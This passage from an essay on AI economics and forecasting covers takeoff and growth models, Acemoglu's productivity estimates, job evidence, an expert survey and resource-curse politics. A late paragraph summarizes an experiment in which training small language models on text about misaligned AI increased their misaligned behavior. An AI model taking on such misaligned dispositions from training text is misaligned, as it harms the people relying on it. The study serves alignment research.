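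He then added a feedback loop. AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks can do some of the work of chip designers and software researchers, so hardware and software improve faster. That AI also makes the economy larger, which leaves more money for training. The next AI system gets more effective compute and can do more of the research. As in the growth models, the work that AI still can't do slows the loop, but the loop cut the 12 years to about five.

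The inputs were uncertain, so Davidson ran the model many times with different values. The median takeoff was about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. The median fell from five years to three partly because AI might automate research sooner than other work, and partly because a large gap is impossible if AI is easy to build. For example, if full automation needs only 1,000 times today's compute, the gap can't be a factor of 10,000.

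Davidson kept a median of three years after allowing for factors the model leaves out, such as delays in deploying AI, but widened the range to include a 10% chance of more than 20 years. The model also put the median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's framework did with the same assumptions about how much compute such AI needs.

At Epoch's current growth rates and Ho's best guess for software, a 10,000-fold increase would take 2.4 years without further acceleration. If both the software guess and Davidson's guess about the gap are right, a short takeoff no longer requires the feedback loop it required in 2023.

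### GATE

Epoch wrote the code for Davidson's model and built a website where anyone could change the model's inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this work. Epoch later published its own model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in *GATE* (2025). GATE is an integrated assessment model that connects compute, automation and economic growth. Climate economists use the same type of model to connect emissions, temperature and output.

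The first part of GATE turns spending on chips and research into effective compute, and the second turns effective compute into automation. Suppose that full automation requires training with 10^36 effective operations and that automation starts at 10^32, again a 10,000-fold gap. Each tenfold increase above 10^32 then automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start, so 10^34 is enough for half of them. Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI work longer on each problem. If 100 times as much compute for running a model is worth ten times as much for training it, a system trained with 10^33 operations can do the work of one trained with 10^34 by using 100 times as much compute per task.

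The third part calculates how much the economy produces with people, machines and "digital workers", meaning copies of AI systems. Some of that output pays for more chips and research, and the cycle repeats. GATE sets each year's investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. If automation will soon yield returns, investment rises in advance. An optional setting adds the possibility that automation stalls partway, which makes investors more cautious.

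Epoch presents GATE as a way to compare scenarios, so it has no headline result like Davidson's three years. A user can cap the size of training runs or tax chips, for example, and see how much later automation comes. The inputs differ a great deal in quality:

| Input | Default value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 10^18 operations a year | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
| Spending on compute | $200 billion a year | Large AI companies' spending in 2024 |
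| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 operations | Hardware details and test scores of Google's Gemini Ultra |
| Spending on software research | $5 billion a year | A guess of 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each |
| Most that software can ever improve | 10,000-fold | Rough arguments that *GATE* calls "highly speculative" |

The first three come from prices, company spending and technical records, although even the training run figure is an estimate. The others are mostly judgment. The paper gives the limit on software improvement as 10,000-fold in one place and 100,000-fold in another, and lets users choose anything from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. If software improves tenfold a year, it would pass the lowest of these limits in under two years and reach the 10,000-fold limit in four.

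The compute needed for full automation and the size of the gap are also guesses, and they largely determine when automation happens and how fast. Better counts of chips would not settle either number. GATE also assumes one benevolent planner instead of competing companies. In the model, workers whose tasks AI takes over either move to other tasks at once or never work again. Epoch acknowledges these limitations, which a labor economist would probably consider more serious than an engineer would.

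### A public good

Chip counts are useful even to people who reject all of these models. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be kept from using. Markets tend to supply too little of public goods, which is a standard reason for philanthropists to pay for them. Epoch's database of AI models is nearly a public good. Anyone may reuse it under an open license, and Dror Poleg's site Old/New includes it in a public dashboard. Gundlach and Lynch's co-author Neil Thompson, whose group at MIT also received money from Open Philanthropy, used Epoch's data for research on prices that would matter to any company that buys AI.

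Data on construction can also show outsiders some of the future supply of compute in advance, because a data center that uses a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. Epoch estimates that the largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips and that Meta's Hyperion will have the capacity of 3.7 million by January 2028. Electricity regulators can use these figures even if they have no opinion on AI risk.

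Tracking computing power also shows when a trend may end. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as that of the largest training runs. Developers can sustain that difference only by using a growing share of the world's chips or by training for longer. Longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training runs' computing power since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months not to be worthwhile, and leading developers may reach that limit around 2027. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch says that once the top companies hold most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on total production. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, so raising production much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

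### Input and effect

Critics can fairly object that compute is an input, like the steel that goes into an army. Donors who worry about catastrophe care about when AI will become superhuman at deception and whether it will kill people if it is not aligned. Davidson's model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to output, but, as he pointed out, it can't predict either of those things.

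Even the link between compute and ability has weakened. Ho wrote in February 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Epoch has responded by measuring abilities directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Epoch's own index of abilities has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, when developers began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The rate for other models is six points a year. Ability is a more direct guide to a system's effects than compute is, but neither shows who will use the system or for what.

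Some of the missing inputs concern organizations. Philip Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He called this a missing parameter in models of an intelligence explosion. People who study how laboratories and companies organize research could help estimate it.

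### The dispute over Mechanize

The other main objection is that research funded by AI risk donors can help people who want AI to advance faster. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, announced Mechanize, a company that would seek the "full automation of the economy." Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked at Epoch, joined him. Mechanize described its potential market as the wages of everyone in the world, about $60 trillion a year.

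Dyos (2025) collected the reactions in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor and said the company was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI. Another critic thought the announcement all but confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI. Epoch did not immediately comment.

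The founders argued that complete automation would cause explosive growth, raise living standards and create goods and services nobody can yet imagine. Besiroglu argued that wages could rise because people would become more valuable in roles that AI could not fill, and that if wages fell, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. The first argument fits badly with a plan to automate everything, since success would leave no such roles. The second depends on who owns the machines and how much governments pay, which growth alone does not determine.

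The founders' departure does not prove the charge against Epoch. AI companies already know how much compute they use, so outsiders probably learn more from Epoch's estimates than the companies do. But research on how to forecast progress or use compute efficiently could be more useful to developers, and Epoch does work for them. Google DeepMind paid for the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and Epoch advertises its advisory services by saying that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust it.

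Donors also paid for some of the ideas behind the company. Two years before Mechanize, Erdil and Besiroglu examined the objections to explosive growth with support from Open Philanthropy, which was interested in such growth partly as a sign of danger. Mechanize pitched the same prospect to investors as a reason to build. A donor can attach conditions to a grant, but it can't control how readers use a published model or where its authors work next. Coefficient Giving made its largest grant to Epoch in 2026, so it evidently still thought the group's work was worth the risk.

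## The case for labor and institutional economics

Mechanize's founders expect automation to make people richer, but a growth rate can't show whether wages would rise. Wages also depend on how companies use AI, who bargains over the gains and what governments tax. Labor and institutional economists study all of these, so critics have a reason to think AI risk donors chose the right discipline but too narrow a branch of it. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the best-known economist in this tradition, shared the 2024 Nobel prize for research on how institutions shape prosperity. He expects AI to add far less to productivity than the donors' growth models allow for.

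### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, starts from a task-based model and a result known as Hulten's theorem. If AI makes some tasks cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly

share of tasks affected × average cost saving

If bookkeeping made up 2% of the economy and AI cut its cost by a fifth, the economy would grow by 0.4%, even if the change felt dramatic to bookkeepers.

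Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks from two earlier estimates. Other researchers had rated tasks worth about 20% of the economy as "exposed", meaning that language models could greatly speed them up. Neil Thompson's group at MIT, one of the donors' larger grantees, had estimated that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of the exposed tasks in computer vision. Acemoglu applied that fraction to all exposed tasks, which gave 4.6% of the economy. To estimate the cost saving, he used experiments in which AI assistants cut labor costs by an average of 27%. Labor is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%.

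Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* Acemoglu lowers his estimate further because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* that in June Acemoglu still expected a gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with output rising by 1% or 1.5%.

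The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Tasks affected | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.70% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

AI capabilities are the same in the first and second rows. The rows differ only in whether companies find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of the exposed tasks or all of them. The more than fourfold difference in the result therefore comes from the economics of adoption, which engineers can't infer from a test score.

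Other economists have used similar methods and reached much higher estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply on an effective altruist forum, also compares Acemoglu's estimate with larger forecasts by other academic economists.

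However, the formula can't settle the dispute over explosive growth, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Even if AI did every task for free, the formula would give a gain of 100%, a single doubling. The formula also leaves out the feedback loop that growth theorists think matters most.

### What has changed since 2024

AI progress has clearly raised some of these inputs. The raters who classified tasks as exposed were judging GPT-4, and current systems can carry out long programming jobs and prove new theorems. Acemoglu accepts this. In *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he praises how AI now does mathematical proofs and dismisses people who think the models produce only plausible noise.

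The savings have probably grown too, because agents can do whole tasks and the experiments only measured people working with an assistant. Clara Shih, a former AI executive at Salesforce and Meta, told CBS that one to three people working with agents can now build software that once took dozens, according to Newsroom America's *CBS News Says AI's Pace of Change Outstrips Anything in Modern Memory* (2026).

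It is less clear that companies find a larger fraction of exposed tasks worth automating. Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide adoption outside coding, and notes that employment in customer service has barely moved. Suppose the exposed share and the cost saving have both doubled, to 40% and 28.8%, but companies still automate only 23% of exposed tasks. The ten-year gain is then 2.6%, four times the original but still modest. If companies automate all exposed tasks, the gain is 11.5%.

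Acemoglu has kept his low estimate while becoming more worried. In an April 2026 interview, he was unconvinced by a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Nobel Prize-winning economist isn’t convinced by Anthropic CEO’s warning*, 2026). By July, recent advances had made him more concerned about near-term disruption (Lichtenberg, *‘We are driving in the fog’*, 2026). In August he told Lichtenberg that he was "very worried" about the outcome unless AI changed course soon. In October, CBS listed him among economists who warn that unemployment could triple within a decade on the current course.

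That warning is hard to reconcile with an essay he published in July, available in Chinese translation as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). In it he expects AI to be able to fully replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. If unemployment starts at 4%, tripling it adds eight percentage points. Perhaps he meant the higher figure as a risk and the lower one as his best guess, but CBS's brief summary doesn't make this clear.

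### What growth models take as given

In a typical growth model, machines take over a task as soon as they can do it more cheaply. Labor economists ask how much cheaper the machines are. Suppose a company pays a clerk $100 to process a batch of insurance claims. If AI does it for $95, the company saves $5 and the clerk loses $100 of pay. If AI does it for $10, the company saves $90, and lower prices may leave customers with more to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Both cases count as one automated task, but the clerk's chances of finding another job are much better in the second. Acemoglu draws the same distinction in claiming that automation raises productivity only when machines are significantly cheaper or better than the workers they replace.

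Taxes can change whether a company hires a person or buys a machine. If labor were taxed at 25% and machines at 5%, the $100 clerk would cost the company $125, while an AI system priced at $110 before tax would cost $115.50. The company would buy the AI even though it uses more resources than the clerk. Acemoglu therefore wants governments to tax labor and capital at the same rate. Growth theorists rarely include such taxes in their models because they may make little difference over a century of growth.

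If a call center can do its work with half the staff, the savings could go to the owners, to customers as lower prices, or to the remaining workers as higher pay. Who gets them depends on bargaining. In the standard production equation, capital's share of income equals α in a competitive market, so a modeler who fixes α at one third has already assumed how owners and workers divide the gains.

Companies can choose whether to build AI that replaces workers or AI that assists them. A school could use AI to predict which pupils will struggle with a lesson so that the teacher can help them, or it could try to replace the teacher. Acemoglu thinks workers gain most when technology creates tasks that nobody did before. In *AI agents are not your coworkers*, from the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, he calls agents sold as replacements for people "a losing proposition".

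He gives four reasons why the industry prefers replacement anyway: its habit of selling software and advertising, a concentrated market that keeps newcomers out, an ideological attachment to superhuman machines, and technology leaders' low opinion of human skill. Besides equal tax rates, he proposes subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data.

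Economists disagree about whether governments can steer technology this way. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Joshua Gans objects to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe uses. He argues that such limits would block most experiments and leave the rest in the hands of a few people, and that society can manage AI's faults as they appear, as it does with people's. The exchange was about AI that misbehaves rather than AI that takes jobs, but the objection also applies to subsidies, since officials would have to guess which uses will help workers. The objection is weaker against equal taxes, which require no such guess.

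### How fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a method, developing useful products and getting people and organizations to adopt them as separate steps. AI researchers may speed up invention enormously, but hospitals and courts still need time to test products, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

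Electric power is their main historical example. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Acemoglu's essay gives a more recent example, the speech transcription program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. It was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from it for about twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. In MIT Technology Review's *Nobel Prize winning economist remains skeptical that AI will replace human workers*, he similarly complains that no AI apps are yet as easy to use as the software that spread quickly in the past.

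People who expect fast change have good answers to some of this. Electricity required new wiring and new buildings, while millions of workers began using chatbots on their own, often before their employers had a policy. An AI system that could do everything a remote employee does would require less reorganization than an electric motor did, because companies already know how to hire remote employees. If established companies were too slow, new ones built around AI could take their customers.

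*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, describes AI companies as the first to use AI systems that do research. Slow adoption at hospitals would then do nothing to slow the development of more powerful AI. This is the strongest reply for a donor worried about a catastrophe that begins inside a laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the wider economy would change quickly, since a drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through trials. The speed of adoption matters more to a donor who thinks most of the danger comes after companies and governments have handed important decisions to AI.

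### The early evidence on jobs

The clearest sign so far that AI affects employment is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers after generative AI became common. Employment of older workers changed little. Brynjolfsson's newer dashboard, which covers 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, shows employment for the same age group in exposed occupations shrinking by more than 4% a year.

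Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark, but the declines weren't strongly linked to whether a worker's company had adopted generative AI. This weakens the case that AI caused them, since companies that don't use AI should not be replacing people with it. Some other cause, such as weaker demand, may have affected the same occupations. Karger and colleagues also cite research showing that the mix of American occupations has been broadly stable and that wages in highly exposed sectors have not fallen.

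Companies' own explanations for layoffs are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs. By October, US companies had given AI as the top reason for layoffs in 2026, according to CBS News' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* (2026). But executives who cut staff because sales are falling may prefer to tell investors that AI has made those workers unnecessary. Brynjolfsson, who has documented job losses among young workers, told the Washington Post in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely*, 2026).

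Researchers don't agree on which jobs AI affects. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Two come from records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness for each task, and counts of AI skills mentioned in job advertisements. The two usage measures are systematically lower, because people often don't use AI for things it could do. The five measures differ most for the jobs that commentators most often call endangered, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

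This matters beyond the youth studies because the 20% at the start of Acemoglu's calculation is also an exposure rating. If a different measure gave 10% or 40%, his result would halve or double. Better measurement of what workers do with AI would improve both the job studies and the productivity forecasts. A donor could pay for this slow, unglamorous work.

### What the economists expect

Open Philanthropy did pay for one large study that combines forecasting with labor economics. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and 13 colleagues, including Philip Trammell, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The team paid the experts $100 an hour.

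Respondents gave overall forecasts for the American economy, then forecasts under three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could perform it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
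| Rapid | AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and cuts years of research to months or days | 14.0% |

Superforecasters were a little more skeptical, with 45.0% on slow progress and 12.6% on rapid progress. The public gave rapid progress 18.1%.

All the groups expected considerable progress in AI, but their median forecasts for the economy stayed close to the historical trend. The labor force participation rate in the table is the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

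| Group | Growth around 2050, overall | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists forecast that labor force participation would be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Among about 270 million adults, that is roughly 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Economists also expected workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050 in the rapid scenario, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. Unemployment would reach only 6%, because many people would stop looking for work.

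No group's median comes near explosive growth, even with machines that outdo people at most things. Growth theorists could object that this makes little sense because, in their models, the economy accelerates once machines can do both research and production. In their written explanations, many of the economists gave reasons for caution, including the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, shortages of power and chips, trade wars and an aging population. But two decades is a long time for such machines to go mostly unused. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may also have stayed too close to the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently.

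The sample has weaknesses too. Only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 63% had never published in a top-five journal, though the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, describes them as leading economists. The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to make up for this, but weighting can't correct for unusual opinions among people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

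### Effects or arrival

Tom Cunningham of METR argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, Acemoglu and the growth theorists would mostly agree about what a given AI system would do to the economy, but they expect very different systems. If so, studying compute trends and forecasting AI's abilities would be the best way to narrow the dispute.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance, a measure of how widely forecasts spread. Imagine two economists who both give the rapid scenario a 14% chance, but one expects it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%. They disagree about effects. If both expect 4% growth in that scenario, but one gives it a 5% chance and the other 40%, they disagree about arrival. Each economist is also uncertain on both points, so the variance has four parts:

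| Source of the spread among economists | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about effects within a scenario accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in forecasts of 2030 growth as disagreement about which scenario will happen. These effects cover everything that could change the economy within a scenario, including wars and recessions. A separate panel in February 2026 also supports this, since its members thought rapid progress more likely but gave nearly the same economic forecasts.

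Cunningham could reply that each scenario bundles many abilities, so two people who imagine the rapid scenario may picture different AI systems, and some of their apparent disagreement about effects is really about what the AI can do. Karger and colleagues admit this but think it is a small problem, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by expecting faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

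The other, more damaging reply is that the arrival of rapid progress matters little in this survey partly because the respondents expect it to have so little effect. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, as most of these economists believe, their growth forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If it raises growth from 2.5% to 30%, their forecasts differ by 3.6 points. A donor who finds the growth models convincing therefore still has reason to pay for more precise arrival dates as a guide to the economy, while one who shares the respondents' view has little.

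Research on adoption could help both donors by showing which of them is right. If companies that can automate a whole department do so within a year, the long lags that economists expect look doubtful. If they still haven't after five years, the growth models need to include more friction. The Danish study suggests that this research requires employment records that can be linked to each company's use of AI.

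Economists can also test policies before a crisis. In Karger and colleagues' survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, and they expected it to raise labor force participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario. Some evidence for retraining comes from an American program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, which shortened participants' unemployment by more than three months and raised their earnings by over $18,000. Only 14% of the economists supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public, so research on job guarantees could change many minds in one group or the other.

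Labor and institutional economics are less neglected than AI safety. Governments, universities and payroll companies already study jobs, and AI companies have started to pay for such research. An AI risk donor would probably achieve more by funding studies that these groups have little reason to support than by funding another count of lost jobs. Such studies could examine which decisions companies hand over to AI and whether the companies can take those decisions back.

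## The case for political economy and sociology

Political economists and sociologists think the most important unknowns about AI are how people and institutions will respond to it. For example, a company that hands decisions to AI may not be able to take them back once its customers, staff or a government depend on the arrangement. Engineers can estimate what a system will be able to do, but people with conflicting interests will decide whether anyone may use it, who pays for it and who keeps the proceeds. Growth theorists usually treat those decisions as fixed inputs.

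### What growth models hold fixed

Epoch AI's growth model, *GATE*, is a useful example because Epoch published a frank list of what it leaves out. One omission that affects the pace of automation is rules that would keep AI out of certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge. Epoch left these for later versions.

Such rules could matter as much as a technical bottleneck. Take the task-based model with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and suppose that AI can do every task in unlimited amounts at no cost, but that laws and union contracts reserve some tasks for people. Output then rises by these multiples:

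| Tasks reserved for people | Workers stay where they are | All workers move into reserved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 |

If a government protects a fifth of all tasks from automation instead of a twentieth, its economy ends up a quarter of the size, or a sixteenth if workers can move. A political economist would try to predict which groups can win such protection. Lawyers have licenses, professional bodies and allies in parliament, while freelance translators usually have none of these. Translators may therefore lose their work first, even if AI is better at drafting contracts than at translating novels. In GATE, economic incentives can affect the timing of automation but not the order in which tasks are automated.

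Tom Davidson expected other countries to copy the first one that allowed full automation, but people in that first country can also organize. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes even scenarios of gradual disempowerment for overlooking this. In the scenarios Jedlička examines, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and nobody meaningfully opposes the process. Jedlička expects movements and countermovements that could slow or reverse it in some countries while it continues in others.

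Investment is another fixed input. Epoch used a single benevolent planner in GATE to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". Real investors, unlike the planner, need to believe they will keep the proceeds. A data center that cost $10 billion and earned $2 billion a year for eight years would bring in $16 billion. If there is a 10% chance each year that the government seizes it or shuts it down, expected earnings fall to about $10.3 billion, which barely covers the cost.

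Governments can also increase investment. American defense funding helped create the internet, and Jedlička notes that some of OpenAI's early backers made their fortunes in the boom that followed. The American and Chinese governments now treat AI as a source of military strength, so they may support it even where the commercial return is poor.

Competition has a similar effect. *AI's Scale* (MacKenzie 2026) suggests that companies keep spending despite diminishing returns because they expect the best model to take most of the market, even if it is only slightly better. Several rivals will each try to build such a model, where a planner would build only one.

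The third fixed input is how the gains are divided. GATE's planner serves a single representative household, so the model treats an economy where ten people consume 10 each the same as one where one person consumes 91 and the other nine consume 1 each. It also does not produce wages or interest rates. Labor economists fill some of this gap by studying bargaining, and political economists ask where bargaining power comes from. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) locates it in control of data, compute and expertise. Belief in scaling laws led companies to build enormous data centers, which left control over AI in a few hands.

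Workers have bargaining power largely because they can stop working. If machines could do their jobs, a strike would cost the owners little, and workers would have to rely on their votes. Votes would protect them only if governments still responded to people whose work they no longer needed.

### The resource curse

Political scientists have studied a version of this problem in countries that depend on oil revenue. If oil sells for $80 a barrel and costs $10 to produce, the other $70 is a rent, or income from owning something scarce. In the 1970s, scholars of the Middle East began using the term "rentier state" for a government funded largely by such income from abroad.

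A government without rents has to tax what its people earn. It must find out their incomes, get them to pay, and avoid ruining the businesses that employ them. Taxpayers want to know how their money is spent, and they can resist if they disapprove. An oil state can collect most of its money from an industry that employs few of its citizens, so it can keep taxes low, hand out jobs and services, and buy off rivals. Citizens then have less reason to complain and less leverage if they do. Oil money can also pay for more police, and it makes holding office more valuable, so rulers may fight harder to stay.

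*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that no country with high oil and gas income had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. It also cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, with 246 estimates, which concluded that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

Some studies test the link with taxes directly. In a field experiment in Blora, Indonesia, people prompted to think about taxation monitored officials more closely, while those prompted to think about a windfall did not. In surveys across 15 African countries, people perceived less tax enforcement and wanted democratic government less when resource rents rose. In Brazil, a 10% rise in federal transfers to towns was associated with a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in corruption uncovered by random audits. Those transfers were not oil money, so the harm may come from any revenue that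 officials don't have to raise from their own citizens. But researchers have mostly found no link between minerals other than oil and less democracy, and they have not explained why.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) presents the main statistical challenge. Some countries may depend on oil because they were badly governed to begin with and other industries never developed. To rule this out, Haber and Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time, using data back to 1800, and found that the link between oil and autocracy disappeared or even reversed.

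Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that foreign companies took most of the rents until the 1970s, when governments in many oil-producing countries nationalized the industry. Once they allowed for a different effect after 1980, the link reappeared in Haber and Menaldo's data. This is a good reply because the theory is about the money governments receive from oil, not the oil in the ground. But it leaves only a few decades of evidence for the claim.

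Oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy and offset the harm oil does to it. In very unequal countries, oil may encourage democracy, because the rich have less reason to fear that voters will take their property. The best-supported finding is that oil helps existing autocracies survive. Its effect on established democracies is disputed, and some studies find that it makes them more stable.

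By analogy, a government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies might have less reason to listen to everyone else. Some donor-funded papers also make this comparison. The shift in revenue would have to be large. Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 15%. If workers receive 55% of national income, they pay about 67% of the tax. If their share of income falls to 45%, as economists expected by 2050 in the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues' survey, they still pay 58%. If it falls to 10%, they pay about 16%, which is closer to the position of citizens in an oil state.

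Ownership also matters. According to a study of five former Soviet oil producers that Ross cites, oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. AI is mostly privately owned, which might protect the tax office but would leave a great deal of power with the companies. The oil studies offer much less guidance on corporate power.

A donor could fund research on how to prevent the problem. For example, if paying taxes makes people watch officials, a government might give AI revenue to citizens and then tax some of it back. An experiment like the one in Indonesia could test whether people then behave like taxpayers or like recipients of a windfall.

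### Forecasts that change what they predict

An option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. In the 1970s, traders on a new exchange in Chicago began to use the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for what an option should cost. In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argue that the formula came to fit actual prices partly because traders used it to spot mispriced options, and partly because the market changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate.

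Sociologists call a theory "performative" if using it changes what it describes. MacKenzie distinguished three degrees of performativity, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarizes. People may simply use a model, behave differently because of it, or make the world more like the model by using it. MacKenzie and Bamford, in *Counterperformativity*, add the opposite case, in which using a model undermines its assumptions. For example, a formula for selling shares when prices fall may assume that the sales won't affect the price. If enough funds follow it, their sales will push prices down further.

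Beckert (2016), in *Imagined Futures*, explains why investors act on such descriptions. They can't calculate the odds of a future unlike anything in the past, so they act as if some story about it were true. Beckert calls these stories "fictional expectations". The stories drive growth, but can also cause a crisis if the imagined future doesn't arrive. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to claims that human-level AI is close. By treating these claims as fact, people help bring the technology into existence.

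MacKenzie's essay on AI follows one such expectation. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has described its founders' early faith in larger neural networks as almost "religious". In 2020, OpenAI researchers published measurements that supported that belief. Five years later, Morgan Stanley expected companies to spend $2.9 trillion on data centers between 2025 and 2028. That spending lets companies train larger models, and if the models are better, investors will have a reason to fund the next round.

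The computer chip industry has a similar history. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target that manufacturers used to coordinate their plans. But neither history shows how much of the progress came from belief, and investors who believe larger models are better may just be well informed.

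A donor who publishes an early date for powerful AI might bring it closer by encouraging investment. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic predictions, since drivers who hear that a road will be busy may avoid it. Similarly, a useful warning about AI might later look wrong because it persuaded a government to restrict the technology.

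Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a different kind of self-fulfilling description in a controlled experiment. They trained small language models on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. More text about misaligned AI led to more misaligned behavior, while more text about well-behaved AI cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Markets work differently, but the experiment had a comparison group, which histories of markets lack. It also suggests that people who write about dangerous AI should consider that AI models may be trained on their writing.

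### Putting unlike things on one scale

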